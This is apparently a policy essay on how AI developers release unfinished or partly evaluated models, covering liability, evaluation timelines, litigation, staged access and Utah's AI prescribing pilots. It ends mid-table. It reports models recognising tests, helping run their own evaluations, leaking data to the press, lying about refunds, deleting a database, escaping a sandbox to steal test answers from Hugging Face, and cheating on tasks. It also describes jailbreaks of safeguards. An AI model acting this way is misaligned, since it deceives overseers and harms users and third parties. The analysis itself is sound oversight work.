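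The argument that a lower price compensates the deployer for taking on risk works best when the deployer can estimate the chance of failure. In early access it usually has no test results to go on, and if the contract forbids benchmarking, it cannot easily produce its own. It knows what a failure would cost but not how likely one is, so it cannot tell whether the lower price is worth the risk. Third parties are worse off still, because they bear part of the risk and may get no discount.

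Developers might offer fewer previews if they had to accept unlimited liability, because a single low-priced feature could produce thousands of claims. Drug companies supply unapproved drugs through expanded access without legal immunity, but to far fewer people at a time. Developers also have options between unlimited liability and almost none. If Anthropic applied its ordinary cap to betas, its maximum liability to the deployer in the example would rise by $199,000, but the deployer would still bear most of the loss.

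Low prices are a weaker justification for a low liability cap when customers pay for a preview and may use it commercially, as they now can with some of Google's previews. The low cap may also give a developer a reason to keep the beta label on if customers are already willing to pay for the preview. If Anthropic moved a feature to general release, for example, the most it could owe this deployer would rise from $1,000 to $200,000. However, cautious customers may refuse to buy until the label is gone, which would give the developer a reason to remove it.

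## AI models released with evaluations unfinished or unpublished

Customers can see from a beta label that a service is unfinished. But developers have also made models generally available without that label when outside evaluators had spent only a few days testing them, or before publishing any safety report. Customers can learn about these gaps only from the system card, which sometimes hasn't been published yet.

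### How long outside evaluators had

Developers run most safety tests themselves but let a few outside groups examine some models before release. The length of these examinations is one of the few facts about testing that outsiders can compare across companies.

METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do without human help, received access to GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025. Its three-week evaluation did not cover the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intends, or the risk of misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

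The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR's access to GPT-5 just reached that length, but its evaluation was about a week shorter. The institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the 20-day minimum.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have published. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong, but those for Claude Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card.

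| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
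| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

None of these evaluations lasted 20 business days. Short windows date back to at least 2024, when METR had six days with o1-preview. The list includes only models whose evaluation period was disclosed, so it may not be typical of the industry. It also does not cover developers' own tests, which usually start earlier. Anthropic, for example, tested several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during training.

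How much access evaluators get matters, as well as how much time they have. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw written reasoning. But METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, but a customer still can't tell whether OpenAI asked for anything to be removed.

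### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model in late March 2025 without publishing a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked why in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told them that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had not published one.

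According to Google, it had finished the evaluation but not published it. Customers could not check this. Google did not say whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model, though the British institute had examined earlier Gemini models.

At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish a report for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report would cover the model's safety evaluations, significant limitations and adversarial testing results. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. These were voluntary commitments to governments, so customers had no claim to a report if Google didn't publish one.

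Other companies were late too. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch. Because of Google's delay, a hospital choosing a model that April could compare Gemini's benchmark scores with its rivals' but not their risks. Outside researchers also could not spot weaknesses in Google's tests while customers were deciding whether to adopt the model. A delay of a few weeks arguably does little harm if the tests were satisfactory, and Nolan and Kahn report no injury from Google's.

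### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Opus 4.6 and acknowledged in it what the tests did not settle.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received an early version of an Anthropic model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so Apollo concluded that it would learn little without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken significant time, and Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in their summary that the work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

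This part of the evaluation was unfinished when customers got Claude Opus 4.6. The UK institute finished its work, but it had only three days, which limited what it could try. It tested only whether the model would sabotage AI safety research when used inside the company that developed it, and found no instance of this. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when shown one real conversation and one test, it identified the test 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model, so it had apparently become better at recognising tests even though it mentioned them less.

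If a model can recognise a simulated task, repeating the task for four weeks only gives more data on how it behaves under observation. Apollo needed time to build different experiments, which is a stronger reason for a longer testing period than repeating the existing ones.

#### Testing under time pressure

Anthropic's own staff were also short of time, and they used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that was evaluating it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that a model with bad intentions could use such access to influence its own assessment. It judged the risk insignificant because it considered its training methods unlikely to produce such a model and had found no evidence of dangerous goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, since Anthropic had looked for that evidence partly through evaluations the model had helped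 to run.

Anthropic's safety policy requires further safeguards for a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which Anthropic could no longer rule this out from benchmarks alone, so the company relied largely on the judgement of 16 employees it surveyed. None of them thought the model could do the job with the tools available then or soon, but some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools. Anthropic wrote that ruling out such thresholds with confidence "is becoming increasingly difficult".

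In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its evaluation process is breaking down and may not give the right answer for a more capable successor. Both judgments seem fair, since nothing in the card suggests the release was reckless, and a process that ends in a staff survey leaves little margin for error.

#### What customers were told, and what happened next

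Anthropic reported in the card that the model was at times "overly agentic" in programming and computer use, taking risky actions without first asking the user. It advised against giving the model powerful tools together with material that looks like evidence of serious wrongdoing by an institution, because in tests the model had occasionally leaked such material to regulators or the press.

In an outside capability test, Andon Labs had the model run a simulated vending-machine business and told it to do what it took to maximise profit. The model colluded on prices and told a customer that a refund was coming when it had decided not to send one. After this test, Anthropic also warned developers to be more careful than with earlier models about telling this one to pursue a single narrow measure of success.

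The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database about two months after the release was running on this model, and the deletion fits the warning about risky actions. One incident isn't enough to tell how common the behaviour is, and Railway's access token made the damage possible. But longer testing would probably not have protected PocketOS, because Anthropic had already found the fault and published it. PocketOS, a small booking-software firm, bought its agent from Cursor rather than from Anthropic, so the warning could help only if Cursor acted on it or someone at PocketOS read Anthropic's system card.

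### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on the same day that Claude Opus 4.6 came out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its published policy for matching safeguards to risk levels. Paying ChatGPT users could use it immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI withheld full access from software that would run the model automatically at scale, and limited the most sensitive security work to vetted professionals.

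Customers received a system card on release day. In it, OpenAI warned that an agent with internet access could follow malicious instructions or leak passwords, and told users to review the agent's outputs carefully and restrict it to trusted sites.

#### The watchdog's claim and OpenAI's answer

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute between OpenAI and The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. For a model with High cybersecurity risk, the framework calls for protections against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its users, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these protections in place. A California law that took effect in January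 2026 requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, so a breach could lead to a fine.

OpenAI answered that the model had completed its "full testing and governance process" and that it was confident it had complied with the law. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra protections only when a model combines High cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's system card.

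The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the claim was still an allegation when the dispute came up again that July.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. The critics have the better case on this point, even if OpenAI's account of its intent is correct. A customer who had read the framework in January could reasonably have expected the safeguards, and would have learned of the narrower reading only from the card for the first model it affected.

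It is harder to say whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for this and relies on substitutes while it develops better tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks", but with a user who can steer it along the way, which falls short of working alone for days. OpenAI had run every test it planned, but the evaluation was still incomplete because those tests could not settle whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the safeguards depended on the answer.

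#### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that two models had broken out of a closed test environment. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not. They used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had no part in the test and had not agreed to any of its risks.

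Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project connected the incident to the February release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of long-range autonomy, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. That is a good question about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also rated High for cybersecurity, but the reported autonomy is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, a different model released five months earlier.

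Several experts thought that the breach had also reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not directly say whether it had, and said it was conducting a review. Johnston thought a plain reading supported the experts but conceded that the wording was disputable, because the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and those used in the breach may not have been severe enough. As in February, OpenAI was the first to interpret a threshold it had written itself.

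### GPT-4o and *Raine v. OpenAI*

A California court may eventually have to decide whether OpenAI tested a model for long enough. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and their lawyers said from the start that they would prove the company had rushed the chatbot to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

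#### What the family alleges

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May. To meet that date, they say, OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. They cite unspecified "reports" for the one-week figure and quote an unnamed employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

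A later suit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeats the one-week allegation in almost the same words but adds no independent evidence for it.

In the GPT-4o system card, which miclchen quotes, OpenAI said that outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. They therefore had about ten weeks before the launch, and their testing continued for about six weeks after it. This is compatible with the claim of a single week of testing if that week refers to the tests by OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. The complaint says that this team later called its process "squeezed".

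The family also argues that before the launch OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although people hold long conversations with it. The family infers this from GPT-4o's scores in the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions on tests that posed one harmful question and recorded one answer, but 73.5% on tests with several rounds of conversation.

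That inference may be wrong, since the later test may have contained harder questions. If it is right, the kind of test mattered more than the number of weeks spent testing, because another month of single questions would have produced more perfect scores and still missed the weakness.

#### What OpenAI has acknowledged and what it disputes

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had learned over time that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. GPT-4o had by then been on the market for more than 15 months. The family argues that OpenAI must have found the problem either in its shortened tests or in the months that followed, and kept selling the product anyway. A trial could establish when OpenAI first knew.

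OpenAI denied responsibility for the teenager's death in a filing on 25 November 2025, arguing that ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. The company pointed to risk factors that existed before he used ChatGPT and to more than 100 times the chatbot had directed him to help. It also invoked Section 230, a US law that protects online services from many claims over content that others supply. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* adds that OpenAI accused him of misusing the chatbot and breaking its terms of service. The family's lawyer called the response disturbing and said it did not address the claim about the rushed launch.

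To win in negligence, the family would have to show not only that the tests were rushed, but also that a reasonable evaluation would have found the weakness, that OpenAI would then have fixed it or withheld the model, and that this would probably have prevented the death.

The case also bears on OpenAI's argument that it learns about safety from real use. The complaint quotes Altman telling an audience in April 2025 that the company gets this feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". The stakes may be low for society when a model is weak, but they are higher for some users. A 16-year-old who accepts the terms of service for a free or cheap account has not agreed to take part in a test.

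#### Where the case stands

No court had ruled on the testing allegation by 1 December 2026. In February, a San Francisco judge combined the Raine case with 11 others, a move that OpenAI supported and Adam's father opposed. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

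Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from product liability law and its stricter standards. The families would then rely more on negligence claims, and the history of the tests would matter more to their case.

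### Deadlines for the missing work

A drug company with an accelerated approval must run a confirmatory trial and send the FDA regular progress reports. The AI developers set their own timetables, and most gave no date. Google said only that its report was forthcoming. OpenAI did not say when it would have a better test of autonomy, and it promised a technical report on the Hugging Face breach once the review was complete.

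Anthropic came closest to setting a deadline. When it released the model before Claude Opus 4.6, it committed to reporting on the risk of sabotage by any more capable successor. It promised the report for Opus 4.6 "shortly after the launch" and published it five days later, concluding that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Customers had the model without the analysis for those five days, a short wait by the standards of medicine. Anthropic also said it remained interested in further outside testing, but neither it nor Apollo set a date for the experiments Apollo had considered necessary.

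A deadline for such work would have to be much shorter than the ones the FDA sets. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5. At that pace, an evaluation that takes three months may finish after many customers have moved to the next model.

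## AI models released first to selected customers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each kept a powerful model from the public in 2026 and gave it to a few customers first. The models had become good at finding software flaws, which helps people attack computer systems as well as defend them. Staged access can also allow more time for evaluations like the one Apollo Research could not finish on Claude Opus 4.6.

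### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it was giving Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that defend important software, and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

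Many of the partners had by then been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic had also spent several weeks using it to look for unknown software flaws and had found thousands. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Maintainers have fixed both. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it had found without helping attackers now.

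These results showed what the model could do, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop a malicious customer from using it to do the same. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first, and would not offer models of this class widely until it had made progress on them.

The partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. They would share what they learned with each other "to the extent they're able", so a bank or a software company could decide that it wasn't able. Under expanded access, by contrast, a doctor must report adverse events to the sponsor. Anthropic accepted a firmer duty than its partners by promising a public report within 90 days. It did not explain in the announcement how it would monitor the partners' use of the model.

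In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for, and moved the existing partners into one of them.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of the Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards.

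Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect and study attacks.

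Three days after the release, the US government used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for every customer. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

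The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if the government trusted the choice of customers more than it trusted the classifiers.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts routine programming work more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier can hardly be the whole reason the government changed its mind. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote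 that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and collaborate on future releases. In its account, Anthropic does not mention any test that Fable 5 had to pass.

### The June executive order and GPT-5.6 Sol

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. It set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Developers would take part voluntarily, and officials had not finished the framework when OpenAI was ready to release its next model. But the government had just used export controls, which are compulsory, to force Anthropic's models offline, so OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse a voluntary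 review.

On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the preview at the government's request and had shared the partners' participation with the government. ABC News, however, wrote that the administration had approved the customers, and The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that it approved them one at a time. OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether the government could reject customers or was only told who they were.

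OpenAI had spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards, using computing power equal to more than 700,000 hours on an A100 AI chip. It judged the safeguards sufficient "for the preview period" in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and said that testing would continue. Four private testing organisations had received access on 3 June, just over three weeks before the preview began and five weeks before the general release. The time between the two releases took them past the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice gives as appropriate for most evaluations.

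OpenAI monitored the preview in several layers. Classifiers checked answers as the model wrote them, and in higher-risk cases a larger model reviewed the conversation before the user saw the rest of the answer. OpenAI could also review a whole account after suspicious activity and suspend it.

The customers' duties are less clear. OpenAI's help page *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* invites feedback but doesn't require customers to report harm. It leaves other questions to each customer's contract, including whether the customer could build the preview into a product for the public. OpenAI's standard terms exclude liability for anything it labels a preview, so a customer would have borne its own losses unless it had negotiated better terms.

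OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reports that the release followed the government's evaluation, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime. OpenAI did not answer Nextgov's questions. Its preview documents do not specify a result the models had to achieve before general release.

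### Gemini 4 Argon

By September, Google had set up its own limited programme for cyber defence, the Fairwind Program, for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). On 30 September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new flagship model as "rolling out soon". Google showed the model first to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that Google was withholding it from the public for now.

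Schenck (2026) reports in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google planned to widen access once it was convinced that the model was sufficiently robust. Paying developers and subscribers to AI Ultra, one of Google's paid plans, would come next, with no date for a general launch, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. On 13 October, 13 days after the first customers got access, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, according to Kavukcuoglu's second *Gemini 4 Argon* post (2026). It is unclear what Google learned in that time, what its partners had agreed to do, or how it monitored them.

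| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the first customers | Anthropic | Anthropic for Mythos 5, then the government approved its return; Fable 5 was open to all | OpenAI, with government approval according to press reports | Google |
| Testing before first access | Unclear how much came before partners had access; safeguards still in development at the announcement | Thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards | Several weeks of attacks on the safeguards; outside testing still under way | Unclear |
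| What customers had to do | Use it for defence; share findings where able | Fable 5: accept 30-day data retention | Follow their own contracts; feedback invited | Unclear |
| How the developer monitored use | Not described in the announcement | Classifiers and review of retained data | Classifiers, a reviewing model and account checks | Unclear |
| What led to wider access | Progress on safeguards was the stated condition | A new classifier and the government's decision | Government evaluation; no published threshold | Google's own judgement that the model was robust |

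### Whether staged access reduces risk

A small release limits how many people can misuse a model and how many are affected if the developer has to withdraw it. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and those people lost access to it without warning for almost three weeks. The withdrawal of Mythos 5 disrupted only a few partners.

The evidence that a preview makes the later release safer is much weaker. OpenAI published one system card when the GPT-5.6 preview began in June and another at general release in July. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 81.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases in June and 80.6% in July. In the July card, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as the safeguards on earlier models, but that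 figure does not measure what changed during the preview.

The July card's safeguards section also includes findings from outside testers that were not in the June version. The UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each technique the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The four private organisations also found weaknesses, all of which OpenAI says it addressed before the launch. Outside testing improved the safeguards, but OpenAI could have arranged it without giving any customer the model.

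The testers' job was to defeat the monitoring system, and they could see its reasoning. Trusted customers have little reason to try to defeat it, but they are better placed than the testers to notice when safeguards interfere with legitimate work, which OpenAI said was one of the things it wanted the preview to test. By July, people whose requests had been blocked in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, could easily retry them on a less capable model. OpenAI does not say whether preview customers had asked for this.

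Early customers also differ from the people who come later. Consumers could not use GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT during the preview. A large company can keep good backups and have specialists check what an agent does, while a firm like PocketOS may do neither. Because there are only 20 early customers, a fault that affects one customer in 200 has only about a 10% chance of affecting any of them.

In all of these limited releases, developers selected customers who were unlikely to misuse the model, but well-meaning customers are just as exposed to the model's own faults. Before the preview, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. The Center for AI Safety reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. Limiting the customers also doesn't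 address the risk from a developer's own use of a model. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began in a test that OpenAI was running itself.

The best evidence that early access has a benefit comes from Mythos Preview, because maintainers fixed serious flaws before the public could use a similar model to find them. However, Anthropic itself found the flaws it described in detail, so those repairs did not depend on giving customers access. The customers' contribution would be fixing flaws in systems that Anthropic could not examine, and the number they fixed matters more than the number they found.

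A limited release also works only if the model stays with the chosen customers. Anthropic reported no breach when it announced Project Glasswing, but the announcement can't show whether anyone else gained access later. It is unclear whether Google's limits on Gemini 4 Argon worked. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was a different kind of failure, since the model was already generally available.

### Who is left out, and who decides

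Project Glasswing's partners include some of the world's largest technology companies. OpenAI admitted only organisations that had an account representative, and offered no application or waiting list. A small security company competing with CrowdStrike, a Glasswing partner, could therefore fall behind through no fault of its own.

Anthropic argues that its partners' systems make up much of what attackers target everywhere. A repair to Linux, for example, also protects hospitals that don't use Mythos. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use, gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and let the maintainers of open-source software apply for access. This is a good defence of a programme for repairing shared software, but a weaker one of the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI was offering a general model for programming, biology and everyday work, so the benefits of early access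 went mainly to the customers themselves.

OpenAI complied but objected to the government's role. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

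Officials may know about threats that a developer does not, and a developer choosing alone has a commercial reason to favour its biggest customers. These are reasons to give the government a role in choosing customers, but they do not justify using unpublished criteria. The government's testing framework was still unpublished in September, so a company that was turned away could not have known what to change.

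#### The evidence behind the June restrictions

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found only risks that other public models also pose. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but most of those models are publicly available, so others can check it.

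David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of advisers on science and technology, blamed Anthropic for the alarm. He said its chief executive had come to Washington in April and in effect described Mythos as a cyber weapon, and he conceded there was "some truth" in that description. Officials who had heard the warning had reason to take a reported bypass seriously before they knew how severe it was. That could justify a pause of a few days while experts checked the report. A ban based on nationality is harder to justify, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal.

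### Criteria for widening access

The June dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had agreed how to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
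- how easily other people can find or obtain it

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. The UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would probably score higher on the second, since they worked across several tasks. The proposal would help a developer decide how urgently to respond, but it does not set a score above which the developer must delay a release or restrict an existing one.

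Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose rules for who may use a model. They sort systems into three tiers based on capability, how independently the system acts, how much harm it could do in its field, and its purpose and safety record. If these indicate different tiers, the highest applies. Only vetted organisations could use a system in the top tier, and every use would be recorded. Within a tier, access would be widest for systems that have passed the relevant safety tests, and a history of incidents would count against a system. An independent body, not the developer, would make these decisions.

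Toh and Jain's tiers would give customers a public statement of the evidence needed before access widens, which none of the 2026 releases provided. But the top tier would include any system offered for autonomous operation, including programming agents that any business can already buy. Toh and Jain also do not test whether their tiers would reduce harm.

A workable rule would have to settle cases like GPT-5.6, where testers were still finding universal jailbreaks when OpenAI wanted to launch. OpenAI went ahead because it considered the model more useful to defenders than to attackers, and because a successful attack would still have to get past its other safeguards. That may have been the right decision, but preview customers had already been using the model for 13 days when OpenAI published the institute's findings in the card for the general release.

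## Utah's trials of AI that prescribes medicines

Two medical pilots in Utah have a public rule for when more customers can join, based partly on the number of patients treated. None of the 2026 model releases came with such a rule. An AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, and an AI from Nolla Health has issued new prescriptions for acne since 5 October 2026. Doctors check all of each AI's prescriptions at first and a smaller share as the pilots grow.

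Practising medicine in Utah normally requires a licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such a rule for one product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For these pilots, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), which appeared three months before Nolla's pilot began.

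### How the two services work

Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service was live by early January. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. These include blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

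A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against an outside database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal; otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can also refer it to a doctor.

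The case for the service rests on a shortage of doctors. In its proposal, Doctronic points out that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. A patient who cannot get a renewal may stop taking the drug, so the service should be compared partly with no treatment. Doctronic's founders had also co-written a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. That evidence is less relevant, because treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

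Nolla treats mild to moderate acne in adults for $4.99 a month. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the AI produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that his clinicians handle anything else and that patients have weekly check-ins.

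| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one: doctors approve every prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
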